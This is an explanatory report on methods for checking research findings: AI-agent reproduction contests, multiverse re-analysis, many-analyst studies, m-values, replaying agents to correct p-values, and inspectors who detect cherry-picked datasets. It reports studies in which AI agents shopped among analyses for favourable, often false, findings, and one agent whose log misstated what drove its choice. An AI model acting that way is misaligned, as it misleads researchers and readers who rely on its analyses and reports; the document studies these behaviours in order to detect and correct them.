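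Other failures came from broken software dependencies, missing files and output that didn't match the paper. Four papers relied on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. In the most damaging cases, the released files contradicted the paper. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% had been trained in the model its authors released. Another presented a table of scores from an AI judge, but the code included neither the judge nor any script that could have produced the table.

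The other effort was an open contest run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv from 15 July to 2 August. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) describes it as a public, claim-by-claim trail of reproductions. Participants used their own coding agents to work on a paper and published a logbook, and an automated judge then ruled on each claim.

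In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute. With about 16 claims per paper, a small share of bad claims would be enough to produce the 23%.

Some of the errors were real, and simply rerunning the code would have missed several of them. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness, a method whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler symbols that make inputs the same length. But some accusations were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Independent teams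 reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the verdict can depend on who checks.

The scoring rules may have contributed. Under the rules Hugging Face (2026) published, a full reproduction and a full falsification each earned two points, a small-scale reproduction earned one and anything else earned nothing. Participants therefore had a reason to present an inconclusive run as decisive, though not to prefer a positive verdict to a negative one. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM* that the organisers tried to limit this by telling the judge not to trust a logbook's own assessment and by re-verifying every claimed falsification. The rules also let participants replace an expensive commercial model with a comparable open one and still claim a full reproduction, if the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. A mismatch could then come from the substitute.

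*RECLAIM* tests how well agents do this work. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 NeurIPS papers, chose one result to reproduce from each, and gave four agents enough computing time to do it. For the 34 papers whose authors had released everything needed, the best agent reproduced 41%. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code. Most failed attempts stopped before using up their budget, using 29% of it on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

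An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose a skilled person with complete materials could reproduce 80 of 100 papers, and an agent reproduces 41 of those 80. The agent fails on 59 papers, but the person could reproduce 39 of them, about two thirds. The agents in the benchmark used fairly light models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, so stronger ones would probably do better. Until they do, a person needs to confirm a failure before anyone holds it against the authors.

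### What a pass proves

When a rerun reproduces the published numbers, the checker knows that they came from that code and those data. This rules out copying mistakes, outdated tables and missing steps, but only back to the point where the checker started. A rerun that starts from the final dataset doesn't test how the data were cleaned, and starting from saved results leaves the experiment itself unchecked. A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code, which go unnoticed unless someone reads the code or writes it again.

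As the Beatles experiment showed, a selectively reported result reproduces perfectly, so a successful rerun is no evidence against selective reporting. A high reproduction rate is a sign that a field keeps good records, but the field may still publish many false findings.

A checker can sometimes find selective reporting by reading the data and code, even though rerunning them can't reveal it. A script may test twelve outcomes when the paper mentions three. The raw data may include an experimental condition that the paper never mentions, or the cleaning code may exclude people under a rule that the paper leaves out. The checker can also compare all of this with the preregistered plan, if there is one. Such discoveries are a strong reason to start from the raw data, despite the extra work.

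Reruns also depend on what the authors chose to share. Many packages contain only what is needed to produce the published tables, and some contain less. In the audit by Iversen and colleagues, only 8% of papers had code for every result that the agent tried to trace. Authors who tidy up their files before sharing usually delete the analyses that led nowhere, often without meaning to hide them.

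## Re-analysing the same data in other defensible ways

In a re-analysis, the checker keeps a paper's data but changes some of the authors' choices, to see whether the finding depends on them. Rerunning the paper's code doesn't test this, because it repeats every choice. Someone re-analysing a drug trial might put back the outliers that the authors dropped, adjust for the patients' age, or measure recovery after six months instead of three. If the benefit appears only with the authors' combination of choices, they may have p-hacked the result. Even if they didn't, the data support the claim less firmly than the paper suggests.

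### Running every reasonable combination

A multiverse analysis, the most systematic kind of re-analysis, repeats the analysis with every combination of reasonable choices. Gao and Xiao (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* because they had AI agents apply it to 324 papers.

The checker starts by listing every choice that could affect the main result and the options a careful analyst might take for each. Some choices concern the sample, such as which years to include. Others concern the variables, such as how to measure a firm's investment, or the statistical model, such as which factors to adjust for. In the median paper, the agents found 26 choices. Even two options for each would give 67 million combinations, so the checker has to cut the list down.

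In the finance study, a separate agent, the auditor, rated each option. An acceptable option had to lead to an analysis that tests the paper's claim, is statistically sound and doesn't duplicate another. The auditor kept options that it considered arguable and rejected 21% of the total as invalid. For each paper, it then picked the four to eight choices most likely to change the result and combined their remaining options in every possible way. It fixed every other choice at one option, typically the paper's own. The median grid varied six choices and contained 192 analyses. (One choice with four options, one with three and four with two would give this number.)

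The auditor also chose how to calculate the p-values before any agent ran an alternative analysis, so that the auditor couldn't shape the grid to suit the results.

The simplest summary of a grid is the share of its analyses that support the claim. Gao and Xiao count an analysis as supportive if its estimate has the published sign and a two-sided p-value below 0.10. This share isn't the probability that the claim is true. All 192 analyses use the same data, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Even if all of them supported the claim, that would be much weaker evidence than support from 192 separate studies.

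The checker should also look at which choices separate the analyses that support the claim from those that don't. One of the finance papers estimated the effect of a state law that took effect at different dates in different states, and 61% of its analyses supported the claim. The result depended almost entirely on which of three estimation methods the agent used. Every analysis using one method supported the claim, compared with 81% using another and only 2% using the third. Someone then has to work out which method suits the data, because the percentages can't show that.

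### How the list can be biased

Whoever writes the list strongly influences the result. In this example, about 90% of the analyses would have supported the claim if the auditor had left out the least favourable method, compared with 2% if it had kept only that method.

A list can also mislead when every option on it is defensible. An author who wants a finding to look robust can add many trivial variations, such as dropping one control variable at a time, and nearly all of them will support it. A checker who wants to debunk the finding can add crude measures and small subsamples, which lower statistical power, so that even a true effect fails most of the time. Simply counting the analyses that support a finding also gives the best analysis the same weight as a barely acceptable one.

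Gao and Xiao tested for one bias of this kind. In 259 of the 324 papers, the auditor had excluded at least one of the authors' own options, usually because it judged the option invalid. When another agent put these options back, average support for the affected claims rose only from 23% to 26%. Removing the options that the auditor had rated merely questionable made even less difference. But each paper had a single auditor, so nobody knows how much a second auditor's list would have differed.

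A checker can give the data to several analysts and let each decide how to analyse it, rather than rely on one list of defensible analyses. No single person then controls the result, though analysts with the same training may all overlook the same option.

### What independent analysts found

Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, used this approach on a stratified random sample of 100 studies published from 2009 to 2018. They picked one claim from each study, and at least five researchers independently re-analysed the data behind it. Other researchers then judged whether the methods were appropriate. More than 450 people re-analysed data, according to *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a summary by the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026).

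The team compared effects using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes did. Of all the re-analyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

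A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. The average original effect was 0.73, so a re-analysis of an average study had to come within about 7% of the published figure. The average effect in the re-analyses was only 0.49, a third smaller, which is more worrying. If authors chose among defensible analyses without regard to the results, re-analysts should get larger effects about as often as smaller ones. Selecting favourable analyses would produce this kind of drop, but there are other possible causes. Re-analysts know the data less well than the authors do and may have used cruder measures, which tend to shrink effects.

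Experiments were 15% to 20% more robust than observational studies, probably because their design leaves analysts fewer choices. Studies with larger samples were no more robust than others. This makes sense because a large sample reduces random error but doesn't determine which variables an analyst should use.

The Institute for Replication, which organises re-analyses in the social sciences, got a result that looks more reassuring. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. In the re-analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility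 in economics* (2024), gave a figure of about 70% across 5,511 re-analyses. It also reported coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages.

| | Aczel and colleagues | Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 from the social and behavioural sciences | 110 from economics and political science |
| Conclusion held | 74% of re-analyses | 72% of significant estimates |
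| Size of effect | 34% within 0.05 of the original | Median of 99% of the original |

The two studies nearly agree on how often conclusions hold and differ mainly on the size of the effects, partly because they use different statistics. A median of 99% means that about half of the new estimates were above that level and half below. The estimates therefore didn't shrink in general, but the median doesn't measure how widely they scatter. If three re-analyses gave 60%, 99% and 140% of an original effect of 0.73, their median would be 99%, but only the middle one would be within 0.05 of the original.

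The analysts also had different tasks. Those working with Aczel and colleagues received a claim and a dataset and designed their own analysis. The institute's teams tested how the published estimates changed under alternative specifications, so their work stayed closer to the original analysis. The finance study gives an idea of how much that closeness matters. Among claims whose main estimate the agents had reproduced, the original analysis supported the claim 81% of the time under the auditor's method of calculating p-values. Average support fell to 64% when the agents changed one choice, 57% when they changed two and 47% when they changed three or more.

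The age of the papers may also have mattered. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, points out that the institute's papers date from 2022 and 2023, and that many of the strongest transparency rules came in after 2018. But most of the institute's papers were observational, which should have made them less robust. The difference in tasks therefore seems a more likely explanation than the difference in papers.

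Findings also differ on whether the analysts' expertise matters. In the institute's project, more experienced teams found lower robustness, while Aczel and colleagues found no link between an analyst's self-rated expertise and agreement with the original. Experienced teams may notice problems that others miss, or they may try harder to overturn a result.

### An AI re-analysis of 324 finance papers

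Gao and Xiao cite an average of 13 working days for a team of people to reproduce an article and check its robustness, which is why they used agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Their 324 papers use 13 natural experiments, which are outside events, such as a change in the law, that researchers use to infer cause and effect without running an experiment themselves. Finance researchers repeatedly study the same events. The database the study draws on lists 62 papers about one US pilot of new short-selling rules. Even if researchers report their own tests honestly, some results will look significant by chance when so many outcomes are tested on one event.

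Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 25% of the analyses in a grid supported the claim, and none did for 23% of the claims. Across all the analyses of these claims, 43% of the estimates had the published sign but were not significant, and 32% had the opposite sign.

Much of the gap between these results and the far better human ones comes from how the study was done. The agents had the original data for only eight papers. For the rest, they rebuilt the dataset from financial databases that had changed since the original analysis, or substituted other data. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others, so some of the low scores probably reflect faulty reconstruction. The grids also changed several choices at once, and the auditor often required a stricter method of calculating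 p-values than the paper had used.

If a claimed effect doesn't exist, about 5% of analyses should still support it, because support requires a two-sided p-value below 0.10 and an estimate in the published direction. The 25% average is well above this. But a chance pattern in the original data would carry over into many analyses of the same data, so the excess doesn't prove that the effects are real.

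The grids are more useful for finding where a claim is weak. In 50 of the 306 claims (16%), a single choice decided whether the claim held, meaning that it held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome variable. A separate agent picked out the choices that most threatened each claim, looked for what the authors had said about them, and found nothing for 42% of them.

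Claims with larger published test statistics were more robust, as expected if results that barely reach significance are the easiest to overturn. Claims about an event's immediate effects were also more robust than claims about remote consequences, but only eight papers made claims about immediate effects. Claims from popular natural experiments were no less robust on average, but among papers using the same experiment, later ones tended to be less robust on some measures. This fits the worry that researchers study the most plausible outcomes first.

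Gao and Xiao warn that a low share doesn't show that a claim is false. A true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise or measures something slightly different. They also warn that the models' training data probably included most of the papers, so an agent might have recalled a published result instead of working it out.

### How unusual a reported result is

Agents that can run hundreds of analyses to check a finding can also search them for a preferred answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and questions but opposite beliefs. For example, they asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave some agents a short prompt stating a pro-immigration view and others one stating an anti-immigration view. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any to look for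 a particular result. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

The two groups' estimates were almost identical in the first round. They diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap grew further when the agents chose which analysis to report. It reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposite views who had studied the same question. A smaller gap remained after the researchers removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, so the agents' choices must have created that gap.

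Most of the reports looked sound on their own. Across this question and three others, 137 of 160 reports (86%) passed a review by another AI model, which checked for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Experts with PhD-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the reports, with three experts on each. At least two of the three approved 31 of them (78%), though the experts often disagreed. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A partisan could therefore commission dozens of reports and publish whichever one best suited their case, and a reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with it.

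Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value to show how unusual a reported result is. A p-value concerns one fixed analysis and imagines new data. The m-value instead keeps the data fixed and gives the chance that another acceptable analysis would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To calculate it, the checker ranks the results of many analyses and finds where the reported one falls:

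m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the published one, the m-value would be 0.03. The m-value is double that share to allow for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

The checker has agents with favourable, hostile and neutral views run the comparison analyses, and a reviewing model removes the flawed ones. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% of their z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

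The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the human teams' statistically significant analyses, compared with 17% among the agents' significant analyses. This suggests that the teams tended to report unusually strong results, although they may also have had good reasons for using methods the agents seldom tried.

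The m-value depends heavily on which analyses are in the comparison set. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of migrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving mostly gave positive ones. A set with more analyses of one type would give different m-values for the same published results. An unusual analysis may be the best one if most analysts use a method that doesn't suit the data, and a typical result can be false if every analysis shares the same flaw.

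The experiment with opposite beliefs may already be out of date. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated it on corrected data and got similar results with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap between the two groups disappeared. But newer models still select favourable results when a user asks for something compelling.

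### Replaying an AI analyst

Gunsilius and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any measured outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes at two dates. The researchers gave the data to AI agents and asked for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the next study. An analyst with one planned test would report a significant effect in 5% of such trials.

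| Model | Trials with a significant finding, all of them false |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

If the tests were independent, running one on each of the 18 measurements and reporting the best result would produce a false finding about 60% of the time. Three of the four models exceeded that rate. The agents could also choose subgroups and statistical models, which gave them many more chances to get a false finding.

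Gunsilius and colleagues correct such p-values by measuring how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Suppose an agent reports an analysis, A, with a p-value of p. If there is no real effect and the agent had settled on A in advance, a p-value of p or lower would occur with probability p. But readers see A only because the agent picked it. They need to know how likely a p-value this low is, given that the agent picked A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the answer:

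Pr(p-value ≤ p, given that the agent picks A) = Pr(p-value ≤ p) × Pr(agent picks A, given p-value ≤ p) ÷ Pr(agent picks A)

The first term on the right is simply p. The rest of the expression is the multiplier, which is how often the agent picks A when the result looks at least this favourable, divided by how often it picks A overall. The formula therefore simplifies to:

corrected p = multiplier × p

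With a multiplier of 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent would have picked A whatever the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays at 0.03. If it would have picked A only when the p-value was 0.03 or lower, the multiplier is 33 and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result provides no evidence.

The finished report doesn't reveal the multiplier, but a checker can estimate it by running the agent again:

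1. Keep the agent's original prompt, its final code and the p-value it reported.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one.
3. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at or below the original, and unfavourable ones.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, and record how often it picks the same analysis.

The checker then needs to work out how often the agent would pick A if there were no effect. In that case, the data would be favourable with probability p, so the overall rate is p times the rate at which the agent picks A on favourable data, plus (1 − p) times the rate on unfavourable data. Averaging over all the subsamples would be wrong, because a real effect makes favourable subsamples more common than they would be by chance.

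The 2.42 comes from a test on the immigration data. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna, on behalf of a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding. Its output was that countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). The researchers then reran the model on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries. It picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The overall rate works out at 6.52%, and dividing 15.8 by 6.52 gives 2.42. The corrected p-value was about 0.030, so the finding remained significant.

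The agent compared six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but in its log it described the comparison as a check on breadth that did not drive its decision.

Statisticians usually correct for multiple tests by counting the tests and raising the p-value accordingly. That doesn't work well here because an agent, like the researcher in Gelman and Loken's example, would run different tests on different data, and the count leaves those out. Replaying the agent shows what it would have done.

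GPT-6.1-Sol analysed a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and reported that the increase had raised employment (p = 0.027). It then counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. On subsamples of the same data, its count of tests ranged from 6 to 194. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, just short of significance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier very close to 1 on the same task, after choosing not to lead with the smallest p-value. But it also reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

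### What the replay method needs

The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials. The researchers also used data from three published studies, in which they had shuffled the treatment or invented one so that no real effect remained. There the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%.

The replay test misses more true effects than a planned test would. When the simulated programme had a real effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 49% of the time. With a larger effect, the planned test would detect it 99% of the time and the replay test 88%. Replays also take time and money, and the most thorough version used 640 replays for every analysis it corrected.

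The method works only if the reported p-value would have been valid had the analysis been fixed in advance. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or households, so the method doesn't yet work for time series. The agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses are the same. It must also pick the original analysis often enough for the checker to measure the rates. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, no replay picked the original analysis again, and the method treats such findings as not significant.

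It is harder to verify that the agent behaves similarly on small and large datasets. The checker measures the multiplier on subsamples, which in the simulations had 200 people instead of 2,000. A pattern that influences the agent's choice in the full data may be too faint to notice in a subsample. The measured multiplier could then be too low, and running more replays wouldn't fix this.

The prompt must also be independent of the data. The replays don't include the selection that happens when a researcher reads the agent's report and asks it to try something else, or gives the agent several datasets and publishes the best result.

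For similar reasons, the method can't correct the work of human authors. People can't forget what they have seen in the data and start again, let alone do so hundreds of times. The choices in a typical paper also accumulate over months of discussion with co-authors and referees, which no checker can recreate. New analysts could work on the subsamples, but their choices would reveal their own habits, not the original authors'. For human work, checkers have to rely on grids and independent analysts, which show how much a result depends on the analysis but not how the authors arrived at it. Even for a paper written with an agent, the checker needs the exact prompt, files and model version. The authors may not have kept these, and the AI company may have withdrawn the model.

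### Chance findings that survive every analysis

No re-analysis can expose a finding that arose because the sample was unusual. Suppose the patients who received an ineffective drug were, by chance, more resilient than those who received the placebo, in some way that nobody measured. They will recover faster however the checker defines recovery, treats outliers or adjusts for age. Every analysis in the grid may support the drug, and independent analysts may all agree that it works. The m-value would be unremarkable, because the other analyses would give similar results. Replaying an agent that had stuck to one planned test would give a multiplier of 1 and leave the p-value unchanged.

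In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, a perfect re-analysis would remove every false finding that depended on flexible analysis but leave those that a single planned test would produce by chance. The share of findings that are false would fall from 77% to 36%, whereas testing each finding once on new data reduced it to about 17%.

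## Testing for cherry-picked datasets by drawing new ones

Rerunning a paper's experiments or re-analysing its data can't expose cherry-picked datasets, because the paper leaves out the unfavourable results. Komiyama and Maehara propose a dataset audit for machine learning, in which an inspector runs the paper's new algorithm on other, randomly chosen datasets and compares the results with the published ones.

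Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing which datasets to report. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 studies of feature selection, the task of deciding which input variables a model should use. Many standard datasets exist for this task, but each study reported results on only 2 to 19 of them. Just four studies included nci9, a complex cancer dataset with nine classes. A developer with enough computing power could have tested a method on all the standard datasets and reported only those where it did well. This doesn't prove that anyone hid bad results, since the studies may have had innocent reasons to skip some datasets.

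### A reporter who publishes the best results

In Komiyama and Maehara's model, a reporter compares a new algorithm with an old one on every available dataset and publishes only the best results. Each result is the improvement on one dataset, such as the gain in accuracy. The improvements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and their true average is zero if the new algorithm is no better than the old one.

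Improvements are convenient to measure in units of their standard deviation across datasets. If accuracy gains have a standard deviation of two percentage points, an improvement of 1 means a gain of two percentage points.

Readers who don't suspect cherry-picking will test whether the average of the published results is above zero. With n randomly chosen results, chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of 1/√n, so it is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 1.645/√n, or 0.52 for ten results. The test is one-sided because the reporter only claims that the new algorithm is better.

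Now suppose that 30 datasets are available and the new algorithm is worthless. The best ten results will average about 1.06, twice what the reporter needs, and the p-value for that average is about 0.0004. (In the best third of a very large collection, the average would be 1.09.)

The same reasoning applies to other things a developer can vary, such as random seeds, the numbers that set a neural network's starting point. Komiyama and Maehara cite a claimed improvement in language models that came only from the choice of seeds.

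### Why publishing more datasets doesn't help

An obvious response is to demand results on more datasets. This works if the reporter has no others to hide. If the number available grows too, it makes matters worse:

| Published | Available | Average needed for significance | Typical average of the best third | Chance of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 82% |
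| 10 | 30 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 99% |
| 30 | 90 | 0.30 | 1.08 | Nearly 100% |

The average needed for significance falls as the number of published results rises, because a larger random sample would be less affected by luck. But the advantage from selection doesn't shrink, because it depends on the fraction of results that the reporter publishes, which is one third in every row.

Komiyama and Maehara prove that with enough published datasets, a false claim becomes almost certain as long as the reporter publishes less than half of those available. They show that even the weakest published result will exceed the average needed, so they have to assume that the reporter discards everything below the middle. In practice, the reporter can keep some poor results, because only the average has to be high.

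For example, a reporter might publish the best 20 of 30 results. All 30 sum to about zero, and so do the middle ten, so the best 20 have about the same total as the best ten and average half as much, about 0.53. That average gives a p-value of about 0.009, and the reporter gets a significant result about 80% of the time. If the reporter hid only the worst tenth, the published results would still average about 0.2, which is significant once there are about 75 of them.

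### Assuming the worst before publication

Journals could instead require stronger results from every paper. Komiyama and Maehara define a conservative p-value, which assumes that the reporter chose the most favourable datasets. If a paper reports results on ten of 30 available datasets, this p-value is the probability that the best ten of 30 results from a worthless algorithm would average at least as much as the published ten. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) A computer can estimate this probability by drawing 30 random results many times and averaging the best ten each time. About 5% of these averages exceed 1.45, so a report would need an average of 1.45 instead of 0.52.

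To set the bar, the journal has to know how many datasets the reporter could choose from. If it assumes 30 when the reporter tried 300, the rule fails, because the best ten of 300 worthless results average about 2.2. If it assumes 300 to be safe, the bar rises to about 2.5 and the rule rejects most real improvements.

Even with the right number, the rule often rejects real improvements from honest developers. Suppose an algorithm has a real improvement of 1, and its developer tests it on ten datasets chosen at random. The ordinary test would detect the improvement 94% of the time, and the conservative one only 8% of the time. Testing on more datasets may not help. If the developer always publishes results for a random third of the available datasets, the threshold never falls below 1.09, so the rule will usually reject an improvement of 1 however many datasets the developer uses.

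The rule also rewards the cherry-picking it is meant to prevent. With a real improvement of 0.5, an honest developer who publishes ten random results has about a 0.1% chance of passing, while one who runs all 30 datasets and publishes the best ten has a 68% chance. Publishing all 30 raises the chance to 86%, because the conservative p-value is then the same as the ordinary one, but a developer who can run only ten datasets can't do this.

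Selected results can be very informative if readers know how the reporter selected them, which explains the 68% even though the same rule almost never accepts the honest report. The average of the best ten of 30 results has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the average of ten random results. A reader who knows that the reporter picked the best ten of 30 can therefore subtract the expected bias of 1.06 and get a more precise estimate than ten random results would give.

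Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove a general version of this. When the noise is normal, a reader who expects selection makes better decisions with the best results from a larger set than with the same number of random ones. With some other distributions, such as the exponential, the selected results are less informative than random ones. Readers tend to do worse when they are unsure how many results the reporter chose from, and readers of machine-learning papers seldom know this number.

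The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues avoids assuming the worst, but it can't help when human developers picked the datasets.

### The inspector's test

The alternative is to let reporters publish with an ordinary p-value, or something close to it, and check for bias afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

1. The field sets a minimum improvement, g. A report counts as a success only if its average is significantly above g, so it must reach g + 1.645/√n.
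2. After publication, an inspector draws m datasets at random from all the relevant ones.
3. The inspector runs both algorithms on them and averages the improvements.
4. The inspector compares the two averages with a two-sample z-test and flags the report as biased if Z is at least 1.645:

Z = (published average − inspector's average) ÷ √(1/n + 1/m)

The denominator is the standard deviation the difference between the averages would have if both sets of datasets were random. When a reporter hasn't selected the results at all, the inspector will flag the report 5% of the time.

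Both parts of this approach have precedents. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) set out a framework for hypothesis tests in studies that compare methods on real data. Large replication projects measure the gap between an original study and its repeat in the same way, by dividing the difference between the two estimates by its standard error, as explained in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*.

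The worthless algorithm's best ten results average 1.06. If the inspector draws ten fresh datasets, the denominator is √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.447, so the test catches the report when the published average exceeds the inspector's by at least 1.645 × 0.447, or 0.74. The inspector's average must therefore be 0.32 or lower. The average of ten random results from this algorithm has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.316, so the inspector will catch the report 85% of the time.

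| Fresh datasets | Difference needed for a flag | Caught if the published average is 1.06 | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 64% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 85% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 97% | 90% |

The last column is lower because the published average also varies. The best ten of 30 results sometimes average only 0.8, and a report with that average is harder to catch.

Milder selection is harder to detect. When the reporter publishes the best 20 of 30 results, the average is only about 0.53. With 20 fresh datasets, the inspector flags the report only if the difference is at least 0.52, so the chance of catching it is about half. The minimum improvement matters more here. If the minimum improvement is 0.5, a report on 20 datasets must average at least 0.87 to count as a success, and the best 20 of 30 worthless results reach that average only about 4% of the time.

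A careful reporter can also make the selection look natural. The best ten of 30 results are unusually close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 instead of 1, and an alert reader might notice. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) presents a model in which the best strategy for someone with a large dataset is to drop observations until the rest look like a natural sample from a better state of the world. From 30 worthless results, a reporter could usually pick ten that resemble a random sample with an average of about 0.6. That is still significant (p = 0.03), and an inspector with ten fresh datasets would catch it only a third of the time. But it would not be enough if the reporter had to show an improvement of at least 0.5, which requires an average of 1.02 from ten datasets.

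### How large the minimum improvement must be

Without a minimum, the inspector would often miss a worthless algorithm whose published result is only just significant. If its published average is exactly 1.645/√n and the inspector draws the same number of datasets, the chance of a flag is only 25% for any n, because the claimed improvement is too small compared with the noise in the inspector's average.

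We can work out how large g must be for the inspector to catch at least 95% of the worthless algorithms that pass the first step. Suppose the inspector draws as many datasets as the reporter published, so m = n.

- The published average is at least g + 1.645/√n, or the report wouldn't have counted as a success.
- The inspector's average is at most 1.645/√n in 95% of draws, because the algorithm is worthless.
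- In those draws, the published average therefore exceeds the inspector's by at least g.
- The inspector flags the report if the difference is at least 1.645 × √(2/n), which is 2.33/√n.

So the guarantee holds whenever g is at least 2.33/√n. The minimum g is 0.74 for ten published datasets, 0.47 for 25 and 0.23 for 100. It is lower if the inspector draws more datasets than the reporter published. For example, 0.48 is enough with ten published datasets and 20 fresh ones.

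Komiyama and Maehara's theorem gives a larger figure, about 3.97/√n at the same 5% levels, because their proof subtracts the reporter's margin of 1.645/√n where it should add it, and a factor of √2 is lost between the proof and the theorem. The printed bound is higher than necessary, so it is still safe to use, but it would exclude more real improvements. With ten published datasets, it would set the minimum at 1.26 instead of 0.74.

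The derivation doesn't use the number of available datasets. A reporter with more datasets to choose from can publish a higher average, but this only widens the gap between the published average and the inspector's. The inspector must be able to draw at random from the relevant datasets, but doesn't need to know how many of them the reporter tried.

A minimum improvement with no inspector behind it doesn't have this advantage. To stop 95% of false claims based on the best ten of 30 results, the minimum would have to be 0.93. With 300 available datasets, it would have to be 1.95, while the figure with an inspector would still be 0.74. The inspector therefore adds rather little when the reporter has few datasets to choose from, and a great deal when there are hundreds. (Komiyama and Maehara prove a bound for this case too, but it is extremely loose. With ten published datasets and 30 available,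 it gives a minimum of about 22 standard deviations.)

In their simulations, Komiyama and Maehara used a minimum of 0.5 with ten published datasets and 30 available. This is below the guaranteed level, but the inspector still detected biased selection more than 90% of the time, because most cherry-picked reports that clear the bar do so comfortably. Under the model, the rules compare as follows:

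| Rule | Average needed | Worthless algorithm accepted (best 10 of 30) | Real improvement of 1 accepted (10 random datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.52 | 99% | 94% |
| Conservative p-value | 1.45 | 5% | 8% |
| Minimum of 0.5, no inspector | 1.02 | 57% | 47% |
| Minimum of 0.5, inspector draws 10 | 1.02 | 5% | 43% |

The conservative p-value and the inspector stop false claims equally well, but the inspector lets through five times as many real improvements. This supports Komiyama and Maehara's view that checking results after publication can work better than trying to control bias at submission. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the inspector has ten extra datasets that someone has to pay to run.

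### False alarms against honest reports

The 43% in the table is a little lower than the 47% above it because the inspector wrongly flags some honest reports. The test is designed to flag 5% of honest reports, but here it flags about 10%.

The inspector's datasets tend to show a lower average improvement even when the developer hid nothing, because readers only see reports that cleared the bar. A developer who chose ten datasets at random and has a real improvement of 1 will clear a bar of 1.02 a little less than half the time, usually with some luck that doesn't carry over to the inspector's datasets.

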